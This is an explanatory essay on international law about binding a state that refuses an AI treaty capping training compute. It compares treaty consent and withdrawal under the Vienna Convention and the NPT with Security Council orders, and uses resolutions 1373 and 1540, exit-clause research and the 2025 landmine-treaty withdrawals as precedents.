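# Binding states that refuse an AI agreement: Security Council orders versus treaty consent and withdrawal

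## How states come to be bound by treaties and by the Security Council

States take on most of their duties under international law by agreeing to them, usually through a treaty, which binds only the states that join it. The United Nations Security Council, a body of fifteen states, can also issue orders that every UN member must carry out, including members that spoke against them. Both treaties and Council orders matter to proposals for an AI regime, meaning binding international limits on AI development with a body to verify compliance, because such a regime could fail if one capable state stayed outside.

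Suppose that 150 states conclude a treaty that caps the computing power anyone may use to train a single AI model and opens their large data centres to inspectors. One state with large data centres declines to join. Its developers can exceed the cap without breaking any promise, and companies from the 150 states may move their biggest training runs there. That state is a holdout, a term that also covers states that join an agreement and later leave it. A state that joins and then cheats is a violator, which is a separate problem. The 150 states can seek the holdout's consent or ask the Security Council to give it an order.

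### Joining a treaty and staying out

The general rules are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). It defines a party as a state that has consented to a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. Every other state is a "third State", or non-party. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a non-party without its consent. For an obligation, Article 35 requires that the parties intend the provision to create one and that the non-party accept it expressly and in writing. For a right, Article 36 presumes the non-party's assent until it indicates otherwise. So the holdout could keep its training runs under the cap for years as a matter of policy without taking on any obligation to the 150 states.

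Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A government whose legislature refused to ratify the AI treaty could end that duty by sending a letter stating that it does not intend to join. The 150 states cannot obtain a valid signature by threatening to bomb the data centres, because Article 52 makes void any treaty procured by a threat or use of force that violates the UN Charter.

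The other way a treaty rule can bind non-parties is by becoming customary international law, a possibility Article 38 preserves. This happens when states in general follow the rule and accept it as law. It usually takes time, and a state that persistently objects while the custom is forming can generally avoid being bound. Custom would therefore do little at first to bind non-parties to a new cap on training compute, especially if the parties kept revising the threshold.

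The Vienna Convention entered into force in 1980 and, under Article 4, does not apply to earlier treaties such as the UN Charter of 1945 and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States signed the Convention in 1970 but has never ratified it. Governments and courts nonetheless treat most of its rules as customary international law, which Article 4 allows to apply to earlier treaties. Nobody seriously disputes the rule of consent in Article 34, but some procedural details, such as how much notice a state must give before withdrawing, are less firmly established as custom.

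### Leaving a treaty

A party may leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent (Article 54). If a treaty has no withdrawal clause setting out how a party may leave and after what notice, the presumption under Article 56 is that no party can. A state can rebut that presumption by showing that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to it, and it must then give at least twelve months' notice. Omitting a withdrawal clause from an AI treaty would therefore make it harder to leave, but would also lead to disputes over what the drafters had intended.

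Under Article 70, withdrawal frees a state from performing the treaty from the date the withdrawal takes effect, but does not affect the obligations and legal situations the treaty had already created. A state that secretly broke the cap in March and left in December would still be responsible for that breach. Under Article 43, leaving also does not remove any duty the state has under other international law.

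A government might also argue that a fundamental change of circumstances, such as a rival's sudden leap in AI capability, released it from the treaty. Article 62 allows this argument only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Parties to an AI treaty would very probably have foreseen sudden leaps, so this ground for withdrawal looks hard to use.

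The most closely studied withdrawal clause is Article X of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Under the treaty, in force since 1970, all parties except five recognised nuclear powers renounce nuclear weapons. A party may withdraw "if it decides that extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to all the other parties and to the Security Council, and state the events in that notice.

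The words "if it decides" leave the judgment to the withdrawing state, and neither the other parties nor the Council need approve it. Other governments can object that the events have nothing to do with nuclear weapons, or that the notice gives no reasons, but Article X provides no judge to hear them. The clause does require three months' notice, during which the Council can consider whether the departure endangers the peace. If the Council acts, it uses its own powers under the Charter, because the NPT gives it none. North Korea invoked this article in 2003.

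Membership of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, is separate from membership of the NPT. The agency was founded in 1957 under its own Statute, and a state can join it without giving up nuclear weapons. Article III of the NPT links the two by requiring each party without nuclear weapons to conclude a further agreement with the IAEA and accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful nuclear activities. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting by which the agency checks that material. India, Pakistan and Israel belong to the IAEA but have never joined the NPT. North Korea left the IAEA in 1994, while it was still an NPT party. If an AI treaty and its inspection agency had separate memberships in the same way, a state could likewise join the agency while refusing the treaty.

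### How the Council makes an order

The Security Council's coercive powers are in Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter. Under Article 39, the Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Wood and Sthoeger, in *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force* (2022), treat this finding as a precondition for any enforcement measure, though they note that the Council has sometimes left it implicit. For example, its 2006 resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme referred to proliferation risks but never used the words of Article 39. To act against a state that refused an AI agreement, the Council would have to find that the state's training runs, or perhaps dangerous AI development in general, threatened the peace. Staying out of a treaty is lawful, so the refusal alone would be a weak basis for the finding. Lawyers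 disagree about how broadly a "threat to the peace" can be interpreted.

Once it has made that finding, the Council may choose measures short of force under Article 41. The article gives examples, including cutting economic relations, transport and communications, and breaking off diplomatic relations, but Wood and Sthoeger describe the list as open-ended. The Council could order the holdout to stop training above the cap. It could also order every other member to stop selling the holdout advanced chips, which might work even if the holdout ignored the Council, since the duty would fall on the suppliers. Article 42 allows the Council to use force if it considers other measures inadequate.

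An order of this kind can build on the work of a technical agency, as it did with Iran. The IAEA had required Iran to suspend part of its nuclear programme. In resolution 1696 (2006) the Council, citing its power under Article 40 to impose provisional measures, made that suspension mandatory. In principle, the Council could do the same for the demands of an AI inspectorate that had no power to give orders itself.

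Article 2(7) of the United Nations Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except for enforcement measures under Chapter VII. A holdout therefore could not use the article to block such measures by arguing that what happens in its data centres is its own affair.

A binding Security Council decision needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto. The five permanent members are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and Article 27 of the UN Charter requires their "concurring votes" on everything except procedure. A permanent member that abstains does not block a decision, a long-standing practice that the International Court of Justice accepted in 1971. The other ten members are elected for two-year terms. At least four of them must vote in favour even when all five permanent members do, so seven elected members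 can stop a resolution by abstaining.

Article 27 also obliges a party to a dispute to abstain, but only in decisions on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI and one paragraph on regional arrangements. The duty does not extend to Chapter VII, so a permanent member can vote on, and veto, enforcement measures against itself. Permanent members also veto milder texts. In February 2022 Russia blocked a draft that would have condemned its invasion of Ukraine, according to *United Nations Security Council (UNSC)*, a chronology from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit. If the holdout in the example were the United States or China, its veto would prevent the Council from binding it.

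If the resolution passes, UN members must obey it because under Article 25 they "agree to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". Article 48 lets the Council require action from all members or only some. Under Article 103, members' obligations under the Charter prevail over their obligations under any other treaty. According to Wood and Sthoeger's *The Legal Nature of the Security Council* (2022), that priority extends to the Council's binding decisions as well as to the Charter itself.

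They rely on the Lockerbie litigation of 1992. Libya argued that the Montreal Convention, a treaty on aviation sabotage, entitled it to try two bombing suspects itself, but the Council had ordered it in resolution 748 to meet demands for their surrender. The International Court of Justice, ruling at a preliminary stage, held that Libya's duty to carry out the resolution prevailed over the Convention. The overridden treaty remains valid, because Article 103 sets aside the lower-ranking rule only to the extent of the conflict, as the UN's International Law Commission explained in a study that Wood and Sthoeger quote. A chip-supply agreement with the holdout would therefore survive an embargo, except for the deliveries that the embargo forbade. A state that had properly withdrawn from the AI treaty could not use its withdrawal as a defence against a Council order to respect the cap, because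 the order's legal basis would not depend on the treaty.

### Which words bind

Much of what the Council adopts is advice. *Security Council Action Under Chapter VII* (2008), a study by the independent group Security Council Report, finds little doubt that a resolution is binding when it contains a finding under Article 39, the phrase "acting under Chapter VII", and the verb "decides" in the paragraph that imposes the duty. "Urges" and "invites" signal a recommendation.

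Two resolutions in NTI's chronology show the difference between urging states to act and requiring them to. In resolution 2310 (2016), the Council urged states that had not joined the treaty banning nuclear tests to sign and ratify it, but they remained as free to refuse as before. In resolution 2397 (2017), it decided that all members shall prohibit listed supplies to North Korea, which legally required them to do so. A resolution that "urged" the AI holdout to join the 150 would leave it free to refuse, however large the majority behind the resolution.

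A single resolution often contains both binding and non-binding language. Resolution 1803 (2008) tightened binding sanctions on Iran under Chapter VII, but only called upon states to act on cargo inspections and public financial support for trade. In resolution 1695 (2006), on North Korea's missiles, the Council left out Chapter VII because of Chinese reservations but used the verbs "demands" and "requires", and the British and Japanese delegates declared the resolution binding. Security Council Report concludes that they were probably right and that the Council can bind members without Chapter VII, a position that France and the United Kingdom had rejected in the 1970s.

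"Calls upon" is the hardest phrase to classify. It is normally a recommendation, but Wood and Sthoeger note that the Council used it in 1966 to authorise force, in a resolution on oil shipments to Southern Rhodesia. The International Court of Justice set out a test for doubtful cases in its 1971 opinion on Namibia, quoted in Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2013). Under that test, a resolution's legal effect is determined from its terms, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions it invokes and any other relevant circumstances. Delegates who want to bind a state that refuses an AI agreement would do better to write "decides", which makes this analysis unnecessary.

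### Consent given in advance

The Security Council's power to bind states also rests on treaty consent. The UN Charter is a treaty, with 193 parties by Wood and Sthoeger's count, and one of its articles obliges members to obey the Council. A holdout can therefore be bound by an order it never agreed to, because by joining the UN it consented in advance to decisions whose content it could not know. Unlike a party to an AI treaty, which would have read the cap before accepting it, a UN member may first learn of a limit when the Council imposes it.

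Because this duty comes from membership, it is uncertain whether the Council can bind a state outside the UN, though it has often addressed its orders to "all States". According to Security Council Report, Switzerland and West Germany cooperated to varying degrees with UN sanctions before they joined, while stressing that their cooperation was voluntary or that they were not members. A holdout might therefore consider leaving the UN, although an embargo would still bind its suppliers.

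The delegates who drafted the Charter at San Francisco in 1945 deliberately left out a withdrawal clause, but they recorded that the organisation would not compel a member to stay if exceptional circumstances made it feel constrained to leave. Only Indonesia has tried to leave. In January 1965 President Sukarno's government, then in armed confrontation with Malaysia, told the Secretary-General that it was withdrawing because Malaysia had taken a seat on the Security Council. In September 1966, after Sukarno had lost effective power, Indonesia announced that it would "resume full cooperation" with the UN. The President of the General Assembly treated the absence as a pause in cooperation, no member objected, and Indonesia took back its seat without applying for admission, paying reduced dues for the time away. On that reading Indonesia had remained a member, and Article 25 had bound it throughout.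 The Council had no order in force against Indonesia during those twenty months, so Indonesia's obligation to obey one was never tested.

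## The case for binding every state by a general Council resolution

UN members have already agreed to obey the Security Council, so it can in principle write one rule for all of them. A general resolution binds every state, lasts indefinitely and does not depend on any one crisis. Critics call this Council legislation. The two main precedents are resolution 1373 (2001), on terrorism, and resolution 1540 (2004), on weapons of mass destruction. If the Council adopted a similar resolution on AI, the 150 states in the earlier example would not need to persuade the holdout to join their treaty.

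### Why one rule for every state

A trafficker in weapons parts needs only one port with weak controls, in any country. Ahlström's *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* reports that the committee overseeing the resolution warned in 2006 that uneven implementation could turn some states' territories into "proliferation pathways". A cap on AI training has the same weakness, because every country that adopts it makes the remaining ones more attractive to a developer who wants to exceed it.

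Treaties also leave gaps that can take years to close. At the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), an open debate on the draft of resolution 1540, Algeria's ambassador argued that no treaty fully protected against terrorists acquiring weapons of mass destruction, so the Council had to respond. Spain spoke of a "legal vacuum". Singapore would have preferred a treaty but thought negotiating one could take years, and Britain argued that only the Council could act with enough speed and authority. The Council adopted the resolution about seven months after President George W. Bush proposed it. Amending the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons would probably have taken much longer, and any amendment would have bound only the states that accepted it.

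A general resolution takes effect without ratification and has no withdrawal clause, so a UN member cannot withdraw from resolution 1540 as a party can from the NPT. Only the Council can repeal the rule, and any permanent member can veto the repeal. This would suit an AI regime whose members feared that one of them would leave as soon as it gained a technical lead. It would also make a badly chosen rule hard to correct, which matters if the rule contains a computing threshold that may be out of date within a few years.

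Opinio Juris' *Legislator of Last Resort* (2007), a symposium paper on the Council and proliferation, adds that non-proliferation is a well-defined subject close to the Council's work on peace and security, and that a uniform rule respects the formal equality of states. Britain's ambassador made a similar point about equality after the vote on resolution 1540, stressing that the duties applied to permanent members too. This equality is limited, since the permanent members negotiated the first draft among themselves and could have vetoed the final one.

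The governments that defended resolution 1540 disagreed about how much power the Council had. Spain described the Council as "legislating for the entire international community" and thought consensus was preferable but not essential. Algeria said that the Charter gave the Council no mandate to legislate and that the Council was acting exceptionally. It also wanted states to negotiate a treaty on the same subject in parallel. Lawyers still dispute whether the Charter allows general resolutions at all.

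### Resolution 1373 and the terrorist-financing treaty

The Council adopted resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington. It ordered all states to make it a crime to provide or collect money for terrorist acts, and to freeze "without delay" the funds of people who commit or attempt them (Musmeci 2023, *Taking stock*). Marschik (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislator?*, argues that the many new tasks the Council took on in the 1990s, including running territories and setting up war crimes tribunals, were each a response to a conflict in a particular place, whereas resolution 1373 created general duties for all states. The lawyer Paul Szasz titled his 2002 article on the change *The Security Council Starts Legislating*.

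Several of the financing duties in Resolution 1373 came from the International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism, which the General Assembly had adopted in 1999. The convention needed 22 ratifications to enter into force and did not reach that number until 2002, so it did not yet bind any state as a treaty when the Security Council adopted the resolution in September 2001. The resolution made some of the convention's central provisions compulsory for every UN member, but only called on states to join the convention itself.

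This is the closest precedent for imposing the core of an unratified AI treaty on every state. It is weaker evidence about states that have firmly refused a treaty, because the financing convention was less than two years old and many governments that had not ratified it had no settled objection to its contents. The attacks had also created unusual agreement that states needed to act quickly.

States responded quickly at first, and 112 had met the resolution's reporting requirement by the end of 2001, according to a count that Ahlström cites. An analysis at Fair Observer contrasts the resolution with the General Assembly's long-stalled talks on a comprehensive terrorism treaty and concludes that negotiating a treaty could not have worked in that emergency. The Council used the same model again in resolution 2178 (2014), on foreign fighters. According to one reading discussed at Just Security,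 that resolution was a further step away from treaty-based law on terrorism.

Passing suitable national laws proved harder. Mirzaei Yengejeh's critical doctoral thesis, *Law-Making by the Security Council in Areas of Counter-Terrorism* (2016), lists among the obstacles the lack of a precise definition of terrorism and governments' differing interpretations of the resolution. Governments told to regulate "advanced AI" would face the same difficulty unless the Council specified which models it meant.

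### What resolution 1540 orders

Resolution 1540 followed the 2003 exposure of a private network, led by the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan, that sold nuclear technology. The main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons dealt chiefly with governments, but after 2001 there were fears that terrorists might buy from such a network. President Bush proposed a resolution in September 2003. The five permanent members then discussed an American draft for months before showing it to the ten elected members, according to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*.

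The final text, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints, affirms that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery threatens international peace. Acting under Chapter VII, the Council then decides five things:

1. States must not support non-state actors that try to obtain, make, move or use these weapons.
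2. States must adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from doing so, or from helping or financing others who do.
3. States must set up domestic controls. They have to account for and protect sensitive materials, police their borders, and control exports and goods in transit, with penalties for breaches.
4. A committee of all fifteen Council members will report on implementation for up to two years. The Council "calls upon" states to send it a first report within six months.
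5. Nothing in the resolution changes the rights and obligations of parties to the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, or the responsibilities of their inspection agencies.

The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or body acting without a state's lawful authority, so its first two paragraphs do not cover a government's own weapons laboratory. The third paragraph is broader because its controls are meant to prevent proliferation in general, including exports to other governments.

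Most of the remaining paragraphs recommend that states draw up lists of controlled goods, help poorer countries and cooperate against trafficking. France said in the debate that the Council was setting the goals and leaving each state to choose its own penalties and regulations. That made the resolution easier to accept but compliance hard to judge. Ahlström observes that the resolution requires "appropriate" and "effective" laws without giving criteria for either, and provides no sanctions for states that fall short.

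### The objections and the final text

Canada, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland asked for the open debate of 22 April 2004, and more than a quarter of the UN's members asked to speak. Almost all of them accepted that terrorists should not get these weapons. They disagreed over who should make the rules and what powers the rules would give the Council.

Pakistan, then an elected Council member, questioned the Council's right to tell states what laws to pass. It also denied that the danger was imminent enough to justify using Chapter VII, and feared that the new committee might demand to know why some countries had stayed outside the NPT. India accepted that the matter was urgent but objected that the Council was legislating increasingly often, and said that states should negotiate arms-control rules multilaterally. It would not accept any interpretation that imposed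 obligations from treaties it had not signed or ratified.

Cuba argued that disarmament obligations required each state's participation and acceptance. It worried that a powerful state might treat the resolution as permission to use force or stop ships. Indonesia thought that global legislation by the Council was inconsistent with the Charter. South Africa objected that without an agreed list of controlled items, hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics might not know which of their materials the rules covered.

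Iran also rejected the idea of the Council as a global legislature, but part of its complaint was that the draft asked too little of states outside the weapons treaties. Its delegate asked, in effect, how the Council could close the gap without requiring those states to join those treaties.

The sponsors revised the draft three times, and all fifteen members voted for it at the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004), on 28 April. Pakistan explained that it could vote for the draft because the sponsors had grouped the binding paragraphs together, limited references to treaty duties to states that were parties to those treaties, and added the word "henceforth". Pakistan took that word to mean that the resolution did not apply to past events, which mattered because it had recently uncovered a proliferation network involving its own nationals.

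At China's request, the sponsors also dropped a reference to intercepting shipments. The United States had wanted authority to seize weapons in transit, but paragraph 10 only calls for cooperation consistent with existing international law. On the use of force, Britain assured members that any enforcement would need a new Council decision. Paragraph 11 leaves room for such a decision by stating that the Council intends to take further ones if necessary.

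Paragraph 5 of resolution 1540, the saving clause, requires states to interpret the resolution so that it does not conflict with rights under the NPT. Without the clause, a state might have argued that the resolution overrode one of those rights, such as the right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, because binding Council decisions prevail over conflicting treaties.

Paragraph 5 protects only parties to the listed treaties, so with respect to the NPT it did little for India, Pakistan and Israel, which had not joined it. They were protected because the resolution did not order them to join the treaty or comply with it. France and the United States had said during the debate that the resolution would not force states into treaties they had declined to join.

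Other objections remained after the vote. Brazil still thought it unnecessary to place the whole resolution under Chapter VII, and Algeria regretted that the text did not call for a treaty on the subject. Switzerland had asked for a provisional regime, but the resolution set a time limit only for the committee, not for the duties. At a debate in February 2007, Indonesia again said it was uneasy about the Council's legislative role, and Cuba criticised the resolution's "deliberately ambiguous provisions", as Reaching Critical Will records.

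The unanimous vote shows that states can accept a general resolution despite doubts about the Council's right to pass one, but it is poor evidence that they would accept an order to give up a programme they value. Pakistan voted for a text that did not restrict its nuclear weapons, and in the same speech it refused any inspection of its nuclear facilities and promised to keep developing its arsenal.

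### How states have carried it out

Only 59 of the UN's 191 members had reported to the committee by the October 2004 deadline, and 129 had by April 2006, according to Ahlström. Most of the missing reports were from developing countries, many of them in Africa and the Pacific. The states that had reported accounted for the great majority of trade in the relevant goods.

In August 2025 the chair of the 1540 Committee said that 185 states had filed first reports and eight had not. Including later additions, states had filed 539 reports in total. Only two states had submitted further information during the period the chair covered. Security Council Report (2026) gave the same count of first reports in March 2026 and noted that 157 states had named an official as a point of contact.

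A report is only a government's account of its own laws. The committee's 2006 review, which Ahlström summarises, compared those accounts with what the resolution required:

| Measure | States reporting it, out of 129 |
|---|---|
| Some export controls covering weapons-related items | 80 |
| A legal framework for border control | 77 |
| Penalties connected with export controls | 69 |
| Laws against non-state actors acquiring means of delivery | 36 |
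| Controls on financial services connected with such exports | 16 |

These figures are twenty years old and do not measure present compliance, but they show that a state could submit the requested report and still be far from complying. Some governments had cited older laws on workplace safety or environmental protection, which did not necessarily cover theft or trafficking. Others had assumed that their legislation under the existing weapons treaties was enough, although those treaties mostly concern dealings between states.

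The committee has lasted far longer than the two years Pakistan welcomed in 2004. The Council has repeatedly renewed the committee's mandate, most recently in resolution 2663 (2022), and expects a comprehensive review by December 2027. Much of the committee's work is now advice and assistance. According to the *1540er* (2026), a newsletter of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), between August 2025 and March 2026 the committee took part in 26 outreach events and published its first voluntary technical guide to national export controls. The Council had made those controls compulsory more than two decades earlier.

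### What India, Pakistan and Israel did

Resolution 1540 bound the three states that never joined the NPT, and all three took steps of the kind it required. Pakistan's parliament passed an export-control act in September 2004, covering goods and technology related to nuclear and biological weapons and their delivery systems. In 2005 India's parliament passed a law on weapons of mass destruction that banned unlawful transfers and prohibited private persons from possessing such weapons. Israel had recently introduced export controls on dual-use materials, technology and know-how when its delegate described them in the Security Council debate six days before the vote.

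It is hard to say how much of this the resolution caused. Israel took its measures before the resolution was adopted, although its government may have anticipated it. Pakistan told the Council it already met most of the requirements and was strengthening its export laws, and the Khan affair had put it under heavy pressure to do so. India said its national policy was already to control such exports. For Pakistan and India, the resolution probably added a legal duty and a deadline to changes they had other reasons to make.

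New Zealand's delegate valued the draft resolution partly because it would impose restraints on states that had "deliberately chosen to stand outside" the main treaties. Its adoption legally bound Pakistan, for instance, to prevent another Khan network, although Pakistan had never accepted the NPT.

However, Resolution 1540 did not impose the NPT on India, Pakistan or Israel. It did not require them to give up nuclear weapons, stop producing material for such weapons, or open all their nuclear sites to the IAEA. Spain had predicted before the vote that the resolution would not lead states outside the treaties to join, and all three countries remain outside the NPT. Mirzaei Yengejeh finds that the resolution had limited effect on the number of parties to treaties on weapons of mass destruction, though negotiations on related agreements accelerated after its adoption.

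### A general resolution on AI

The following sketch shows what the Council might order if it used resolution 1540 as a model for AI. It does not reproduce any government's proposal. The first five paragraphs adapt parts of that resolution, and the last two add limits on what states themselves may do.

| Operative paragraph, in paraphrase | Nearest part of resolution 1540 | Does it go further? |
|---|---|---|
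| 1. States must not help unlicensed developers train models above a set amount of computing power. | Paragraph 1 | Only in its subject |
| 2. States must require a national licence for such training runs and punish anyone who trains without one. | Paragraph 2 | Yes: states would need a regulator for a lawful industry |
| 3. States must keep records of advanced chips, secure large data centres and control chip exports using a common list. | Paragraphs 3 and 6 | Partly: resolution 1540 only encourages national lists |
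| 4. States must report to a Council committee every year. | Paragraph 4 | Partly: resolution 1540 only calls for a first report |
| 5. Nothing here changes the rights and obligations of parties to an AI treaty. | Paragraph 5 | No |
| 6. No state may carry out or license training above a fixed ceiling. | None | Yes: it limits governments' own programmes |
| 7. States must admit international inspectors to large data centres. | None | Yes: resolution 1540 has no inspections |

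Suppose the Council adopted only the first five paragraphs, and the holdout's largest company wanted to train a model with ten times the computing power that the 150 states allow. The holdout's government could comply fully by issuing a licence, recording the chips and mentioning the training run in its annual report. Similarly, Pakistan can meet its duties under resolution 1540 by guarding its nuclear materials and controlling exports while keeping its weapons.

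The five paragraphs would still prohibit developers from moving to a country with no AI regulator, make chip smuggling harder, and require the holdout to know which large models its companies were training. That may be most of what the Council needs to order if the main fear is that a criminal group or a reckless company will train a dangerous model without any government's approval. To address the risk that a government will approve such training, the resolution also needs paragraph 6, and probably paragraph 7 to check compliance.

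Both paragraphs would require much more of states than they accepted in resolution 1540 in 2004. Pakistan voted for that resolution but refused inspections. New Zealand, a supporter, warned that it was "very hard" to build a full system of verification and compliance through a Council resolution, and regarded the draft as a stopgap until states could negotiate treaties. An AI inspectorate would need detailed rules on access, trade secrets and disputed findings, and the states whose data centres it inspected would expect to help write them.

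Even the milder paragraphs would have less support in existing law than resolution 1540 had. By 2004 most states had accepted treaty duties against the spread of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and the Council had called that spread a threat to peace in 1992. The argument in Opinio Juris that non-proliferation is a carefully delimited subject is also hard to extend to AI, because ordinary businesses use the same chips and data centres. South Africa's concern about hospitals and universities would apply to far more institutions.

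Paragraph 6 would also determine how much a state could gain by leaving the AI treaty. If its ceiling matched the treaty's cap, a state that left would gain no freedom to train larger models. Without paragraph 6, the state could leave the treaty, license its developers to exceed the cap, and still comply with the Council's order.

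## The case for consent and a right to withdraw

The case for consent is that states accept stricter limits when they choose them and know they can leave if circumstances change. The hardest parts of an AI regime for the Council to impose would be a ceiling on governments' own training runs and international inspections to check it. Most NPT parties accepted similar duties by treaty when they renounced nuclear weapons and agreed to safeguards.

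Governments negotiating a treaty do not know how the other parties will behave or what will happen after they join. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) compares an exit clause to an insurance policy against an agreement that turns out badly. Because the clause lowers the risk of joining, it should attract more states and let them negotiate deeper commitments. It also lets a government that can no longer tolerate a treaty leave lawfully instead of staying in and cheating.

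In the earlier example, the holdout's government might think the cap sensible today but fear still being bound by it when a rival outside the treaty is about to overtake the country. The 150 states could offer the holdout a right to leave after a set notice period. If it then joined, inspectors could enter its data centres and the other parties would learn what it was training.

The same clause can weaken the treaty. Helfer points out that parties may leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and that states that expect others to leave have less reason to invest in complying. But if leaving is too hard, some states will refuse to join and others may break the rules in secret. Most exit clauses therefore require notice, usually of six or twelve months, and the departing state must meet all its obligations until the notice period ends.

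### What research on exit clauses has found

Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied a random sample of 142 agreements from the UN's treaty series. According to Helfer's summary, 60 per cent had an exit clause. Almost all the human rights agreements had one, but more than half of the security agreements did not. Most of the agreements were bilateral and would end if either state left, so the figures may not apply to large treaties such as the NPT.

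Koremenos and Nau also analysed 86 agreements, presumably the ones with exit clauses, and found that notice periods were longer where states had more to gain from breaking their promises (reported in Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020, *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*). This suggests that negotiators design the clauses deliberately, but it does not show that the clauses persuade more states to join.

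In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one withdrawal for every 21. States had withdrawn from 191 (3.5 per cent) of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, and from 14 per cent of those concluded in the first five years after the war. Leaving a particular treaty is therefore uncommon, although from 1975 onwards a state left some multilateral treaty every ten days on average.

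Helfer's argument that a right to leave widens membership is plausible but theoretical, and these counts cannot confirm it. He excluded treaties without an exit clause, so his data cannot be used to compare treaties with and without one. The records rarely give a state's motive, and some departures were administrative, such as leaving an old treaty to join its replacement. The low rate of departure could mean that exit clauses do little harm, but it could also mean that states mostly join treaties that require little of them. Negotiators also choose exit clauses to suit the subject and the likely members, so even a strong correlation between such clauses and wide membership might have another cause.

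Peacock and colleagues come closer to a test. They coded the notice periods of 619 environmental treaties and modelled which ones states signed between 2004 and 2014, allowing for each treaty's subject, popularity and strictness, among other things. In their main model, the odds that a state would sign were about ten times as high for treaties requiring more than twelve months' notice as for those requiring exactly twelve, and about one-sixth as high for those requiring less. Treaties with no stated notice period, some of which may not allow withdrawal at all, had a little over half the odds of the twelve-month treaties.

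The last result fits the idea that states prefer treaties they can leave. The other two suggest that they also want assurance that their fellow parties cannot leave suddenly. But only about 2 per cent of the treaties had notice periods longer than twelve months, and in the data for 1994 to 2004 such periods were associated with fewer signatures. Peacock and colleagues also found that states tended to sign treaties with the same notice periods as those they had signed before, which may reflect officials' habits more than any judgment about risk. Treaties that provided for sanctions, or gave more authority to an international body, attracted fewer signatures. An AI treaty with an inspectorate might have the same difficulty, regardless of its exit clause.

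### Why the NPT's drafters included a right to leave

The NPT's withdrawal clause came from the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), two former NPT negotiators, one American and one Soviet, recount this history in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*.

The American and British governments wanted a right to withdraw from the test ban partly because they did not expect China to join. The US Senate, whose consent the treaty needed, might have insisted on a right to resume atmospheric testing if China began, as it did in 1964. The Anglo-American draft listed specific grounds for leaving, including a violation by another party and a test by a non-party that endangered the withdrawing state's security. Under the draft, a party that wanted to leave could also request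 a conference of all the parties to assess the situation.

The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, held that any country could escape treaty obligations that became contrary to its supreme interests. He preferred a general clause based on sovereignty and wanted no wording that hinted at China. The negotiators settled on the wording "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty". They dropped the proposed conference and kept the three months' notice requirement.

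When the United States and the Soviet Union adapted this clause for the NPT in 1968, they added duties to notify the Security Council and give reasons. Brazil objected that the Charter gave the Council no role in treaty withdrawals. The American delegate replied that the Council ought to discuss a situation that could affect international peace. The Soviet delegate added that the Council should hear the reasons directly from the withdrawing state. Brazil also proposed more grounds for withdrawal, but found little support.

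Bunn and Timerbaev conclude that the NPT's drafters meant to discourage withdrawals, and that the other parties and the Security Council may judge whether a state's reasons for withdrawing are adequate. The two additions to the withdrawal clause support the first conclusion. The second is more contestable, because the clause leaves the decision to the withdrawing state, and the United States called withdrawal a sovereign right at the NPT's 2005 review conference.

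This history shows that the two governments that drafted the clause regarded some right to leave as a normal condition of a serious arms treaty. The evidence that a state needed such a right to join comes from the test ban and the US Senate. Bunn and Timerbaev do not name any government that would have refused the NPT without Article X. The NPT also initially ran for 25 years, which gave hesitant states another limit on their commitment. Its parties extended it indefinitely in 1995.

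### The landmine departures of 2025 and 2026

The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel landmines. Article 20 lets a party leave without showing that extraordinary events have occurred, but requires it to give "a full explanation" of its reasons, as Helfer notes. The party must send its notice of withdrawal to the other parties, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council, and it remains bound for six months afterwards. If it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict ends.

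Five states gave notice of withdrawal under the article in 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June and left on 27 December. Finland gave notice on 10 July and left on 10 January 2026, and Poland gave notice on 20 August and left on 20 February 2026. They were the first of the convention's more than 160 parties to leave.

All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and they gave the same basic reason. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended withdrawal, saying that the military threat to NATO members bordering those two countries had grown significantly. Russia never joined the convention and has used landmines widely in Ukraine. A holdout had made the treaty less valuable to its neighbours, as American senators had feared China might do in 1963. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the convention.

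The six-month notice period gave the other parties a warning and time to urge the five states to reconsider, but none of the five reversed its decision. During that period they could not lawfully make or acquire mines, but they could plan to. In July 2025 Lithuanian and Finnish officials said they expected domestic production to begin in 2026.

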